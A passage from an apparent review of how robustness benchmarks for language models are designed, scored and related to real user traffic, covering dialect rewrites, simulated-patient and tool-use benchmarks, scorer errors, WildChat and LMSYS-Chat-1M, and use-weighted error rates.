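Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, used grammar rules to rewrite multiple-choice questions in six varieties of English. On MMLU, GPT-4o-mini scored 71.5% in standard American English and 65.4% in Chicano English, but at least 2.8 points of that 6.1-point gap come from comparing different sets of questions. The standard English score covers 11,672 questions, while the Chicano English score covers only the 6,772 that the rules changed. Of the changed questions that the model had answered correctly in standard English,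 it still got 95.2% right. Its standard English score on those 6,772 questions can therefore have been at most 65.4/0.952, or 68.7%, which makes the drop on matched questions at most 3.3 points.

Pan and colleagues also applied the grammar rules one at a time. Three rules caused much of the accuracy loss: "it" in place of "there" (as in "it's a problem" for "there's a problem"), a missing "is" or "are" before a noun, and "y'all" for "you". On questions where one of these rules applied and the model had been right in standard English, that rule alone accounted for at least 45% of the loss under the full dialect.

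This is more informative than the dialect label, but it counts only losses because it leaves out every question the model first got wrong. Gemma 2B scored 34.1% on MMLU in both standard American and Singaporean English, yet it lost 21.6% of the answers it had previously got right, so it must have gained about as many on questions it had got wrong. Losses under the grammar rules therefore need to be compared with losses under a harmless edit, like the paraphrases Yang and colleagues used.

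### Changing two things separately and together

Real inputs often differ from test questions in several ways at once, and the combined harm may be larger or smaller than the separate harms suggest. To find out, the tester needs four results from the same questions: the baseline, accuracy with perturbation A, accuracy with perturbation B, and accuracy with both. The interaction is the loss beyond the sum of the two separate drops:

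extra loss = acc(A) + acc(B) − acc(baseline) − acc(A and B).

Suppose a model scores 90% on the unchanged questions, 80% with perturbation A and 75% with perturbation B. The separate drops are 10 and 15 points, so if they add up, the model should score 65% with both. If it scores 50%, the extra loss is 15 points. A negative extra loss means that the two perturbations overlap, as typos and second-language English often did on tasks with a fixed answer.

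Some studies instead assume that each perturbation removes a fixed proportion of the correct answers. The expected accuracy is then 80 × 75/90, or 66.7%, and the ratio of observed to expected accuracy is 50/66.7, or 0.75. The two methods can give different results for small interactions, so a tester should choose one in advance.

Interactions are also harder to measure than single drops, because chance variation in all four results adds to the uncertainty. If each result in the example came from a separate set of 100 questions, the 95% interval for the extra loss would run from about −1 to 31 points. Using the same questions for all four results usually narrows the interval.

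*MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026) is designed around such comparisons. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, acted as doctors and questioned simulated patients before giving a diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.5 played the patients, following a script for each case. Each of the 85 cases appeared in 17 configurations: one with a cooperative patient, ten with one difficult behaviour and six with two. Across the five models, this makes 7,225 dialogues.

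Fabricated symptoms lowered average accuracy the most, from 78.8% to 56.5%. Fabrication was also the only single behaviour that significantly lowered accuracy in all five models. Withholding information lowered the average by 9.9 points. Incoherent speech alone did not lower accuracy, perhaps because incoherent patients talked more and so revealed slightly more of the relevant facts.

Luo and colleagues used the ratio method for combinations. The table applies the additive formula to their published results, averaged over the five models.

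| Patient's behaviour | Expected accuracy | Observed accuracy | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating and incoherent | 58.8 | 40.9 | 17.9 |
| Fabricating and in denial | 46.1 | 37.4 | 8.7 |
| Fabricating and withholding | 46.6 | 40.2 | 6.4 |
| Withholding and incoherent | 71.3 | 69.2 | 2.1 |
| Withholding and in denial | 58.6 | 60.0 | −1.4 |
| Withholding and domineering | 60.7 | 67.3 | −6.6 |

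All three combinations with fabrication did more harm than the sum of the behaviours' separate effects. Testing each behaviour alone would have missed the largest interaction, because incoherence looked harmless by itself. The last row shows the opposite pattern, where adding domineering behaviour to withholding did little further damage because both restrict what the doctor can learn.

One case shows how fabricating and withholding information can interact. The patient had a harmless form of vertigo, with an attack that lasted about three minutes and began when he moved his head. All five models diagnosed it correctly when he only fabricated or only withheld information. When he only fabricated, he first claimed that the attack had lasted 10 to 15 minutes, but later corrected himself. When he also withheld information, he never corrected himself, and four models diagnosed a temporary interruption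 of the brain's blood supply. The fifth, Qwen 3.5 Plus, got the diagnosis right after asking whether the attack had started when he moved his head.

The comparison between fabrication and withholding is less reliable, because the study did not make the two behaviours equally severe. In the vertigo case, the patient who withholds facts reveals them if the doctor asks directly, explains why they matter and reassures him. The study also has no human doctors for comparison. In another case, a patient with a dangerous drug reaction invents a headache and a stiff neck, and four of the five models diagnosed meningitis. Claude Opus 4.6 found the true cause by asking about medication, so the information was available, but it is unclear how many doctors would have asked.

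Each dialogue also ran only once. Some cases that a model diagnosed correctly at baseline and under each behaviour separately failed when the two behaviours were combined. The failure rate was 35% to 44% for combinations that included fabrication and 11% to 16% for the others, even though the others showed little or no extra loss on average. Some of those failures would probably have occurred even if the researchers had repeated an earlier dialogue unchanged.

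### Scoring each stage

A final answer can be wrong because of a mistake several steps earlier. Suppose a user asks for metro directions from a hotel to an exhibition centre, and the model can call one tool that calculates routes and another that estimates travel times. If it picks the travel-time tool, the answer will lack a route. A scorer that checks only the answer might record a failure to report the result properly, when the model's mistake was choosing the wrong tool.

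*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) scores the stages of such a request separately: selecting a tool, understanding its description, supplying the right details and interpreting what comes back. It tests seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, with 16 simulated tools and 15,456 test records. It uses four families of perturbation, each aimed at a different point in the process. The table gives average success rates in per cent. On the unchanged tasks, the models averaged 97.9%.

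| What changes | Light | Medium | Heavy | Most common source of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names and descriptions of tools | 99.5 | 91.9 | 84.1 | Wrong tool |
| Wording of the user's request | 95.8 | 86.6 | 49.4 | Wrong tool |
| Information that the tool returns | 62.0 | 52.8 | 21.6 | Wrong details |
| Reports of delays and faults | 95.4 | 60.3 | 50.6 | Misread report |

Models coped well with renamed tools but badly with damaged results. Within the last row, models correctly judged whether to retry a failed request 94.9% of the time but recovered the right final result only 73.8% of the time. A developer would therefore gain little by teaching these models when to retry.

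The scoring program traces a failure by working backwards from the visible error to the earliest stage that could have caused it. The visible error and the assigned source differed in 64% of failures with fault reports. However, the program uses a list of the errors that each family should produce, so the last column of the table partly reflects the researchers' expectations.

For each failure, Zheng and colleagues checked the stage assigned as its source by asking whether correcting that stage would have rescued the task. It would have in 71 of 98 failures, but 48 of those had only one error, so correcting it was bound to work. The 28 failures in which one error seemed to have caused others are more informative. Correcting the assigned source would have rescued 23 of them. It would have rescued none of the 22 failures with several independent errors.

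Average success rose from the medium to the heavy level of perturbation in only one of the 28 combinations of model and family. With fault reports, gemini-2.5-flash succeeded on 43.1% of tasks at the medium level and 55.6% at the heavy level. Zheng and colleagues explain that a clear failure can be easier to classify than an ambiguous mixture of old and new data. This is plausible, but with only one such case, chance may have contributed. The result is still a reason to look at how obvious a problem is as well as how much of the input it affects.

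The low scores for damaged results also need careful interpretation. In the hardest subtype, which removes parts of the returned information, models succeeded on 14.2% of tasks. A human annotator could recover at least part of the answer in all 20 of the lightly damaged examples but in only seven of the 20 heavily damaged ones, so a model's failure on the other 13 is not evidence of a weakness.

The benchmark also combines perturbations from different families, and the results depend on severity. At the medium level, the models had a success rate of 44.8%, lower than the roughly 53% predicted by adding the separate losses. At the heavy level, they scored 20.0%, higher than the predicted rate of about 4%. The extra harm from combining perturbations therefore disappeared at the heavy level, probably because of a floor effect. The same effect could occur with the pairs of edits in *Brittlebench*.

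### Grouping failures without fixed categories

All of these tests start from categories researchers chose, so they can miss a weakness that nobody thought of. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) instead groups questions by which models fail them. For example, if the same four models fail a chemistry question and a programming problem while all the others pass both, the method treats them as similar.

Saban took 2,664 questions from six benchmarks and kept the 1,253 that at least one of four recent commercial models had failed. A clustering program then sorted these questions into 25 groups based on which of 18 models passed or failed each question and, with much less weight, a numerical summary of its text. Most groups contained questions from more than one benchmark. GPT-5.4 named each group after reading five typical questions.

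To test the groups, Saban left out one model at a time, rebuilt the groups from the other 17, and predicted which of the new groups the left-out model would mostly fail. The best method was to predict that it would fail the same groups as the most similar of the 17. Given one group that the left-out model mostly failed and one that it didn't, this method would rank the first as the likelier failure about 88% of the time, compared with 74% for a majority vote of the 17.

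The groups were also useful for choosing a short test for a new model. With 50 questions spread across the groups, the estimated order of the model's weaknesses had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the true order. Choosing 50 questions at random gave 0.34, and spreading them evenly across the original benchmarks gave 0.64. But with 100 questions, spreading them evenly across the benchmarks did slightly better than spreading them across the groups.

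These results concern new models on known questions, so they don't show that the groups predict failures on new questions. Developers would need such predictions to anticipate failures in use. GPT-5.4 wrote 1,203 new tasks aimed at the groups, but the paper doesn't compare models' failures on them with the predictions. Assigning a new question to a group is also difficult, because the method depends mainly on knowing which models fail that question.

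The names of the groups are even less certain. In a check of an earlier version with 15 groups, GPT-5.4-nano rated only 54.7% of the sampled questions as fitting their group's name. It also classified four of the groups differently from GPT-5.4 on whether they reflected poor reasoning or missing knowledge.

Some groups may have formed because of the testing software. At least one of the four commercial models failed 98.2% of the questions in MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, but only 17.7% of those in HumanEval, which tests much the same skill. In a group about business governance, GPT-5.4 failed 96% of the questions, while the much older Llama 2 70B failed 22%. Saban evaluated the commercial models directly but took the results for most of the open models from an archived leaderboard. A difference in prompts or scoring would explain this contrast better than a gap in GPT-5.4's knowledge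 of business. Saban suspects a similar fault in a separate set of conversations, where GPT-5.4 failed nearly all of one group and the other four models failed none.

### When the scorer is wrong

Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, measured how much the scoring rule matters by applying several rules to the same answers. In one test, a model looks at an industrial part and answers "Yes" or "No" to whether it is defective. If the scorer finds no clear choice in the reply, the benchmark's own rule selects the option spelled most like the reply. One model replied "The object is a nail," which the scorer matched to "Yes" and marked correct.

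On 1,670 questions, Pixtral-12B scored 65.6% under this rule and 44.4% with every unclear answer marked wrong. Llama-3.2-11B scored 74.1% and 52.2%. Three other models always answered in the expected format, and their scores didn't change.

Neither rule was accurate. People read 110 of the unclear answers and found that the model had chosen an option in only 23% of them, although the benchmark's rule marked 72% correct. In 17% of cases, the stricter rule gave no credit even though the model had stated the correct answer in words. Hasan and Lwowski recommend reporting scores under at least two rules, along with how often answers break the required format.

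If a perturbation changes the form of a model's answers, the scorer may fail to parse correct ones, which can make the drop in accuracy look larger than it is. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 original questions right and appears to get 72 right after an edit, but the scorer could not parse 20 of the later answers. If a person finds that 16 of those 20 are correct, the real drop is 2 points instead of 18.

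Such faults also occur outside image benchmarks. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) audits tests of cybersecurity knowledge. One model scored 0.3% when its answers had to match the key exactly and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a scorer that could parse only 44% of a model's answers and counted the rest as wrong. It also warns of the opposite error. If an edit never reaches the prompt that the scoring program uses, the model receives the original question twice and appears perfectly robust.

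*Flaw or Artifact?* gives an example of how rigid scoring can exaggerate a model's sensitivity to the prompt. On school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 points across 12 prompts when the scorer compared the probabilities of the answer options. The standard deviation was 0.5 points when another model judged the written answers. But the study also found some real sensitivity. When people graded the answers to 50 questions from each of six datasets, at least one prompt changed whether the answer was correct on 27% of the questions. For graduate-level science questions, the figure was 48%.

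A model used as a judge can recognise a correct answer in an unexpected format, but style may also affect its scores. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five judges strongly preferred answers with Markdown formatting to plain prose with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. If a casually worded question leads a model to reply in plain prose, such a judge could give the reply a lower score even though the content is just as good.

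Newer judges still have this problem. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) measures how many verdicts change when a test introduces a possible source of bias, beyond the number expected by chance. On this measure, averaged over 12 tests, the typical 2026 judge changed 9.7 verdicts in 100, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o. A tester can check for a style effect by putting all the answers into the same format and having the judge score them again.

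An apparent failure can also come from an error in the scoring, the question or the answer key. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to review questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. In three benchmarks drawn from public sources, 148 of the 152 cases were due to such errors. One scorer gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18. For these benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only apparent failures, so they would not have found wrong answers that the scorer had marked correct. A robustness audit should sample answers marked correct as well as those marked wrong, because wrongly accepted answers can hide a drop in performance.

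### Testing a proposed cause

Once the scoring is sound, the tester can check a diagnosis by predicting the results it implies. Suppose a model scores 90% on a set of questions in standard English and 75% on the same questions in a dialect, and the tester suspects that the drop comes from the dialect's omission of "is". The table shows the results to expect if that feature alone is responsible.

| Version of the same questions | Expected accuracy |
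|---|---|
| Standard English | 90 |
| Full dialect | 75 |
| Full dialect with "is" restored | About 90 |
| Full dialect with a different feature removed | About 75 |
| Standard English with "is" removed | About 75 |

The fourth row rules out the possibility that any change towards standard English would help. The fifth tests whether the missing word alone is enough to cause the failures. If removing "is" from standard English lowers the score by only 3 points, but restoring it to the dialect recovers all 15 lost points, the missing word lowers the score mainly in combination with other features. Pan and colleagues applied single rules to standard English, as in the fifth row, but did not remove those rules from the full dialect.

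Zheng and colleagues tried two repairs on GPT-5.4-mini. When the tools had unfamiliar names, the diagnosis was that the model chose the wrong tool. Adding a clear alternative name beside each unfamiliar one raised the model's score from 21 to 30 out of 30 tasks, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.004). When requests were reworded, the diagnosis was the same, although many of the visible errors were in the details the model supplied. Telling the model to reason step by step about those details left its score at 21 out of 30, as expected if the choice of tool was the problem.

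The second result is useful because it tests an explanation that the visible errors seemed to support. The first result is weaker evidence than it looks, because giving the model clear names largely undoes the perturbation. A stronger test would have applied both repairs to both sets of tasks. Clear names should then help on tasks where unfamiliar names caused the failures and make little difference on the others.

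The tester should try any repair on new questions, and rerun the failed questions without the repair to see how much of the improvement comes from chance. The repair should also not change accuracy on the unperturbed questions. If a longer prompt raises accuracy on both perturbed and unperturbed questions, it may have made the task clearer without affecting the suspected weakness.

Further training can also test a diagnosis. *EvalTree* (2025) builds a profile of a model's weaknesses and uses a language model to write training examples for them. Training on these examples worked slightly better than training on examples drawn directly from the questions used to find the weaknesses. To confirm a diagnosis, the tester would also need to train a copy of the model on the same number of examples aimed at a different weakness. If both copies improve equally in the cells under study, the extra training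 may have helped for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis.

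## Do constructed test inputs resemble what people send?

A tester who traces a model's errors to a missing "is" still doesn't know how many users leave the word out. Constructed inputs can differ from real ones in form (such as how many words have typos), in content (such as what the user wants done), and in how often each kind of input occurs. Checking for these differences requires a record of what people type, but companies that run commercial chatbots often keep their records private for competitive reasons (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023, *LMSYS-Chat-1M*).

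### Two collections of real conversations

Researchers therefore often use two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contain about a million conversations each. Both come from free websites that didn't require an account. To build WildChat, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave people access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models if they agreed to share their conversations. The LMSYS-Chat-1M website let people talk to one model or compare two, and attracted visitors by publishing rankings of the models.

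| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2023 to April 2024 | April to August 2023 |
| Internet addresses | 204,736 | 210,479 |
| Models | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 25 models from several developers |
| Exchanges per conversation | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Share of exchanges in English | 53% | 78% |
| Average length of a user's message | 296 tokens | 70 tokens |

The two websites attracted people with different aims. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the LMSYS conversations as evaluation sessions, in which users probe and compare models. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) think WildChat is closer to real needs and find more tasks that are odd or poorly defined in LMSYS-Chat-1M. For example, someone comparing two chatbots may well ask a riddle whose answer they already know.

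Many kinds of user are missing or rare in both collections. People who use a chatbot through their employer or a company's own app had little reason to visit either website. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), for example, analyses conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot that the researchers can't release. People with confidential documents were probably less willing to share their conversations. The United States, Russia and China account for 47% of WildChat's users, and the nine locations Zhao and colleagues list include no country in Africa, South Asia or Latin America. Neither collection records users' age or education, and both contain only text, so they leave out photos and speech.

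Zhao and colleagues also removed names, phone numbers and email addresses from WildChat to protect privacy, so it is a poor source for testing whether a model can extract names from hastily typed messages.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found groups of near-identical messages that scripts, rather than people typing, had probably submitted in batches. A later version of WildChat runs to July 2025 but has huge spikes in daily use. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* uses only the conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of the non-conversational activity, so the paper's evidence about ordinary use is more than two years old.

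### What people ask for, and at what length

Zhao and colleagues used an automatic classifier to sort the opening messages of a sample of English conversations by task. Creative writing and other writing help made up 61.9%, analysis and explanation 13.6%, coding 6.7%, factual questions 6.3% and mathematics 6.1%. Robustness tests have almost the opposite emphasis. Many use school maths or multiple-choice questions, and HELM left open-ended writing out of its robustness scores.

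By contrast, when Zheng, Chiang and colleagues sorted messages from 100,000 English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M into 20 topics, they found that most concerned coding and software. They warn that the repeated messages from scripts may have distorted this result. They also left out messages shorter than 32 characters or longer than 1,536, which would exclude a follow-up such as "make it shorter" and most pasted documents. *WildVis* (2024), which describes a tool for exploring both collections, reports a cluster of chemistry requests in LMSYS-Chat-1M and a cluster in WildChat about writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. So even a collection of a million real conversations may mainly reflect who visited the website where they were collected.

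Constructed test inputs can also differ in length from what people send. MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions that people wrote to test chat models, averages about 92 tokens per question. WildBench, a set of 1,024 questions chosen from the same source as WildChat, averages about 499. Liu and colleagues, who report these figures, also had GPT-4o-mini rate the questions' complexity on a scale of 1 to 5. The averages were 3.85 for MT-Bench and 4.31 for WildBench.

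WildBench selected challenging tasks, so the gap doesn't mean that real messages are five times as long as benchmark questions. The average WildChat message, at 296 tokens, is much shorter than a WildBench task, and the average LMSYS message, at 70 tokens, is shorter than an MT-Bench question. WildChat's average is also a poor guide to a typical message. The standard deviation is 1,609 tokens, so a few very long messages, many probably containing pasted text, must be pulling the average up. A benchmark made up only of 296-token questions would match the average but leave out both the short requests and the very long ones.

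*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measured how closely two benchmarks of harmful requests resemble 9,089 messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M. One measure compared the words in each pair of texts, and the other used a neural network to compare their meaning. On the word measure, the average similarity was 0.18 between requests within the benchmarks and 0.057 between the benchmarks and the LMSYS messages. On the meaning measure, the averages were 0.19 and 0.055.

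These figures would be easier to interpret if we also knew how similar LMSYS messages are to one another. Ordinary messages cover so many subjects that two chosen at random may also score about 0.05, and the low similarity to the benchmarks would then partly reflect that variety. Kaur adds that ordinary traffic is not attack traffic, so a safety benchmark can be unlike everyday messages and still resemble real misuse. Kaur did not measure any benchmarks of ordinary robustness, which should resemble everyday messages.

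### Real edits from Wikipedia

Tests can also be more realistic if they use changes that people have already made to a text. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) took nine sets of reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia passages and searched each article's history for an edit to the passage. They used the paragraph before the edit as the original and the paragraph after it as the perturbed version, with the same questions for both. They kept a pair only if the perturbed paragraph still contained all the accepted answers to at least one question.

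The first test covered 16 older models, including BERT and RoBERTa, and used two versions of SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. The real edits lowered scores very little, and the largest overall loss was 1.5% of a model's original score.

Wu and colleagues then gave 26 newer models the questions on which the older models had failed after an edit. All 26 did worse on the edited passages. On the 234 questions from the first version of SQuAD, GPT-4o fell from 93.2% to 85.9% and Gemma 7B from 82.1% to 68.4%. Larger models were not always more robust. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 lost 10.7 points, while the 7-billion-parameter version lost 6.8. These results show that newer models share some of the older models' weaknesses, but the drops are larger than a typical edit would cause because the researchers chose passages already known to cause trouble.

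The other seven datasets did not go through this selection. Across 13 models, the average loss ranged from 3.9% of the original score on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions to 22.2% on DROP, whose questions often require counting or arithmetic. Some of the DROP loss may come from damaged questions, because if an editor corrects a number in a passage, the old answer may still appear in the text even though the calculation now gives a different one. People could still find the correct answer in 86% of 210 edited SQuAD passages that had caused errors, so even this simpler dataset contained some invalid items.

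The location of an edit mattered much more to whether a model failed than its kind or size. Among answerable questions, the sentence containing the answer was unchanged in 71.5% of the cases where all the older models still succeeded, but in only 34.5% of the cases where at least one began to fail. The kind of edit did not predict failure. Copy-editing and added detail were common both in passages that caused errors and in those that didn't, and vandalism sometimes helped a model find the right answer. The size of the edit had almost no correlation with failure either. A severity scale that counts changed characters, like Golsefid's, would not capture this difference in location.

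Wu and colleagues retrained six of the older models on passages altered by 13 kinds of synthetic noise, which changed characters or words. This generally helped the models with real edits, sometimes more than training on real edits did. Earlier research on machine translation had found no such benefit. Wu and colleagues did not test whether robustness to synthetic noise predicts robustness to real edits, and they leave that question to future work.

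A smaller drop after retraining can be misleading, however. DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, originally scored 70.5 on the unedited passages and 47.6 on the edited ones, a drop of 22.9 points. After training on real edits, it scored 63.4 and 51.9, a drop of 11.5 points. Most of that reduction came from a 7.1-point fall on the unedited passages, while the score on the edited ones rose by only 4.3 points.

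A tester could check whether artificial edits are a good substitute for real ones by applying them to the same Wikipedia passages, matching the real edits in size and location, and seeing whether the same models do badly on both. Even if the results were similar, they would only justify using artificial edits for documents, because Wikipedia editors usually try to improve an article that others will read, while someone typing a question to a chatbot may not reread what they typed.

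### How prompts change with time, users and place

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) examines how the whole mix of requests changes, which individual edits can't show. Seegmiller and Preum used the opening messages of 479,000 English conversations from WildChat. They divided the messages by time into 12 equal periods, which they call months, and by location into nine regions, including California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. They also divided them into eight groups of users, based on when a user first appeared and how many messages they sent per day.

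Seegmiller and Preum measured shift mainly with MAUVE, using samples of 1,000 messages. MAUVE compares how often two collections contain similar kinds of text. A score near 1 means the collections are nearly alike, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. Random samples from all of WildChat scored 0.96, which shows how much difference to expect from chance.

To measure the effect on performance, they trained three base models on each of 27 datasets, producing 81 models. The base models came from the Qwen and Llama families and had 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each dataset contained messages from one group and the replies that OpenAI's models had given. Each trained model then answered 100 messages from a different period, user group or region. GPT-4o compared its replies with those of a matched model, which started from the same base model but was trained on data from the group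 that supplied the test messages. For each message, GPT-4o chose the better reply or declared a tie.

The table gives the averages over the three base models. The published rates do not quite add up to 100%.

| Test messages come from | MAUVE | Loses to matched model | Wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A later period | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Another user group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Another region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

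Seegmiller and Preum describe the average loss rate of 73% as a large drop in performance. But a model can lose a comparison by giving a slightly less helpful reply, so the figure does not mean that accuracy fell by 73% or that 73% of replies were wrong. The effect over time was modest, with unmatched models losing 44% of comparisons and winning 37%, although losses tended to grow as the gap between training and testing widened.

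A change in what people ask can't fully explain why the results for user groups and regions are so one-sided. User groups differed slightly less than time periods on MAUVE, yet their loss rate was twice as high. The choice of matched model may be part of the reason. For regions and user groups, all of its training data came from the group being tested. For time periods, its training data came from every period up to and including the one being tested, so for the eighth period, only about an eighth of the data came from that period.

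Repeated messages could also have helped the matched models. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates but noticed that frequent users often send variations of one template. A matched model may therefore have trained on a message almost identical to one in the test. One could test this by training two models on separate random samples from all of WildChat and counting how often each wins. The main results include a random baseline of this kind for MAUVE but not for the loss rate.

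Some of the difference between regions may be due to language. The researchers meant to include only English, but one of their published examples from Paris is in French. They also read 90 pairs of messages and found that later ones tended to be longer, with more explicit instructions about format. Even a benchmark that perfectly matched messages from early 2023 could therefore be out of date.

The experiment is most relevant to a company that trains a small model on its own customers' messages and then offers it to new customers. It does not show that a general chatbot works worse in Paris than in California, because developers train general chatbots on far more varied data than the 5,000 to 10,000 messages used here.

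### Questions rewritten by simulated people

When real messages from a group aren't available, a tester can ask a language model to imitate the group. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) started with 100 short character descriptions that mention details such as a job or hobby. They paired each description with each of 12 traits, covering native language, age, education, and gender or sexual identity, to make 1,200 personas. A language model then rewrote test questions in the style of each persona.

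To control for the effects of rewriting, the researchers also had the model rewrite every question in Standard American English. A language model checked whether the correct answer still followed from each rewritten text, and the researchers discarded any item that failed. When a second model repeated the check, the two models agreed on about 85% of items.

Ten open models, including Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3 32B, answered short questions about a text, common-sense multiple-choice questions and data-science programming problems. Truong and colleagues report that scores varied with the persona on all three, with average gaps of 20, 11 and 28 percentage points between the highest-scoring quarter of personas and the lowest-scoring quarter. These appear to be relative differences rather than percentage points, because their example, Qwen3 32B, fell only from 78% to 73% on the common-sense questions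 and from 18% to 12% on programming. Choosing the best and worst personas by their scores also inflates the gap.

On the short questions, different models tended to do badly with the same personas (correlation 0.84). The correlation was 0.44 on programming and only 0.07 on the common-sense questions. A style that lowers performance on one task may therefore have no consistent effect across models on another.

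Fourteen personas were in the bottom quarter for at least six of the ten models on all three tasks. Nine of the 14 had not finished high school, and four were elderly. Texts from the lowest-scoring personas had simpler sentences and more words that express uncertainty, while those from the highest-scoring personas were more academic and technical.

This result does not show that chat models serve people with less schooling worse. Truong and colleagues did not compare the rewritten questions with anything such people had written, and they say the personas are not meant to represent how real groups write. The rewritten questions varied more in phrasing than the originals, but that does not make them realistic. The instructions called for correct American English with no grammatical errors. A real person who left school early might make spelling mistakes that the persona never makes, or might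 write more directly and with less hesitation.

The results show that models respond differently to styles that another model associates with age or education. To check whether the imitation is accurate, a tester could ask people from each group to rewrite the same problems in their own words. If the models lost about as much accuracy on those versions as on the simulated ones, the personas would be a useful substitute, even if a reader could tell the two sets apart.

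### Which real features do the tests capture?

Robustness tests are best at imitating small, separate changes. People hit neighbouring keys, reword requests and revise documents, and a tester can reproduce each of these without changing the correct answer. The amount of change is often less realistic, as in the heaviest edits of *Brittlebench* and Joshi's health study. None of the studies of WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M discussed here reports how often users misspell words. Counting the errors in a few thousand messages would give testers a realistic range of severity levels.

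Tests of conversation capture how people add details gradually, but they leave out much of what else people do. About 41% of WildChat conversations have more than one exchange, and 3.7% have more than ten. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS. More than half of these messages contained feedback on the model's previous reply, and most of that feedback was negative, such as a correction or a request for something missing. The true share of messages with feedback is probably lower, because most of the LMSYS conversations came from an earlier study of feedback. Still, the simulated users in Laban and colleagues' experiment only reveal more of the original request, so the experiment doesn't test how a model responds when a user says it is wrong.

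Ambiguous requests and mixed-language messages are harder to imitate. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) notes that WildChat contains many of both. Benchmarks that need a single correct answer have to leave out ambiguous requests. A better test would accept several reasonable replies, including a question asking what the user meant.

The mix of tasks is the least realistic feature of most robustness benchmarks, because they include so little open-ended writing. Testers can correct for some differences in frequency by giving common tasks more weight, but they can't do this for tasks the benchmark leaves out.

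None of the sources used in these studies is a public collection of speech or images comparable to WildChat. The speech and chart tests described earlier used artificial inputs. A useful first step would be to collect recordings and photographs from people who agree to share them, so that testers could compare a model's errors on real and artificial inputs.

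## What can the results say about a model in use?

A company that plans to offer a chat model to customers needs to know how often the model will fail them. A benchmark's table gives the error rate for each cell, but not how many of the customers' messages will fall into that cell. The benchmark also measures only the model's answers, and a customer may misread a correct answer or never ask the right question.

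### Weighting the cells by use

The overall error rate is an average of the cells' error rates, weighted by use. If eᵢ is the error rate in cell i and wᵢ is the share of messages that belong to that cell, then

E = Σᵢ wᵢ eᵢ, where Σᵢ wᵢ = 1.

Suppose a model answers questions about orders and makes errors on 4% of cleanly typed messages, 8% of misspelt ones and 12% of dictated ones. With equal weights, the average is 8%. If 80% of the messages are clean, 15% misspelt and 5% dictated, the overall rate is

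0.80 × 4% + 0.15 × 8% + 0.05 × 12% = 5%.

The same test results predict an error rate of 11% for a company with the opposite mix, where customers dictate 80% of their messages and type only 5% cleanly.

Now suppose that customers also send photographs of receipts, which make up 10% of all traffic, and that nobody has tested these. The three tested types make up the other 90% and contribute 0.9 × 5%, or 4.5 points. The model might get every photograph right or every one wrong, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 4.5% to 14.5%. In general, if u is the untested share,

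(1 − u)E ≤ overall error ≤ (1 − u)E + u.

The range is as wide as the untested share, and further tests of the other cells can't narrow it. If the company assumed an error rate of 5% to 30% on photographs, the range would shrink to between 5.0% and 7.5%, but the company would need evidence for that assumption.

Chance adds further uncertainty. If the estimate for cell i comes from nᵢ independent questions, the standard error of the weighted average is

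SE = √[Σᵢ wᵢ² eᵢ(1 − eᵢ)/nᵢ].

With 100 questions in each of the three cells, the standard error is 1.6 points, so the 95% interval around the 5% estimate runs from about 2% to 8%. More than nine tenths of the variance comes from the clean messages, because they have so much weight in the estimate. A tester who wants an accurate forecast should put most of the questions in the common cells, but one looking for weaknesses needs enough questions in every cell.

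The calculation assumes that the test questions in a cell are about as hard as the customers' messages. If the misspelt test questions are one sentence long and the misspelt complaints run to several paragraphs, the 8% figure may be much too low. The calculation also assumes that the mix of input types stays the same. If the company added a dictation button and 20% of all messages moved from clean typing to speech, the forecast would rise from 5% to 6.6% even though the model hadn't changed.

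### Users and errors that the average hides

The 5% of messages that customers dictate could come from everyone now and then, or from a small group who always dictate, perhaps because they find typing difficult. The overall error rate is 5% either way, but in the second case it is 12% for the people who dictate and about 4.6% for everyone else. Over 50 messages, that is six errors for someone who dictates and two or three for someone who types.

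The company can find such groups by calculating the weighted average separately for each user, using that user's own mix of messages, and reporting the result for the worst-served tenth of users. Worst-tail degradation is a similar measure for questions. The per-user calculation requires several messages from each person, so a random sample of messages from a large service isn't enough.

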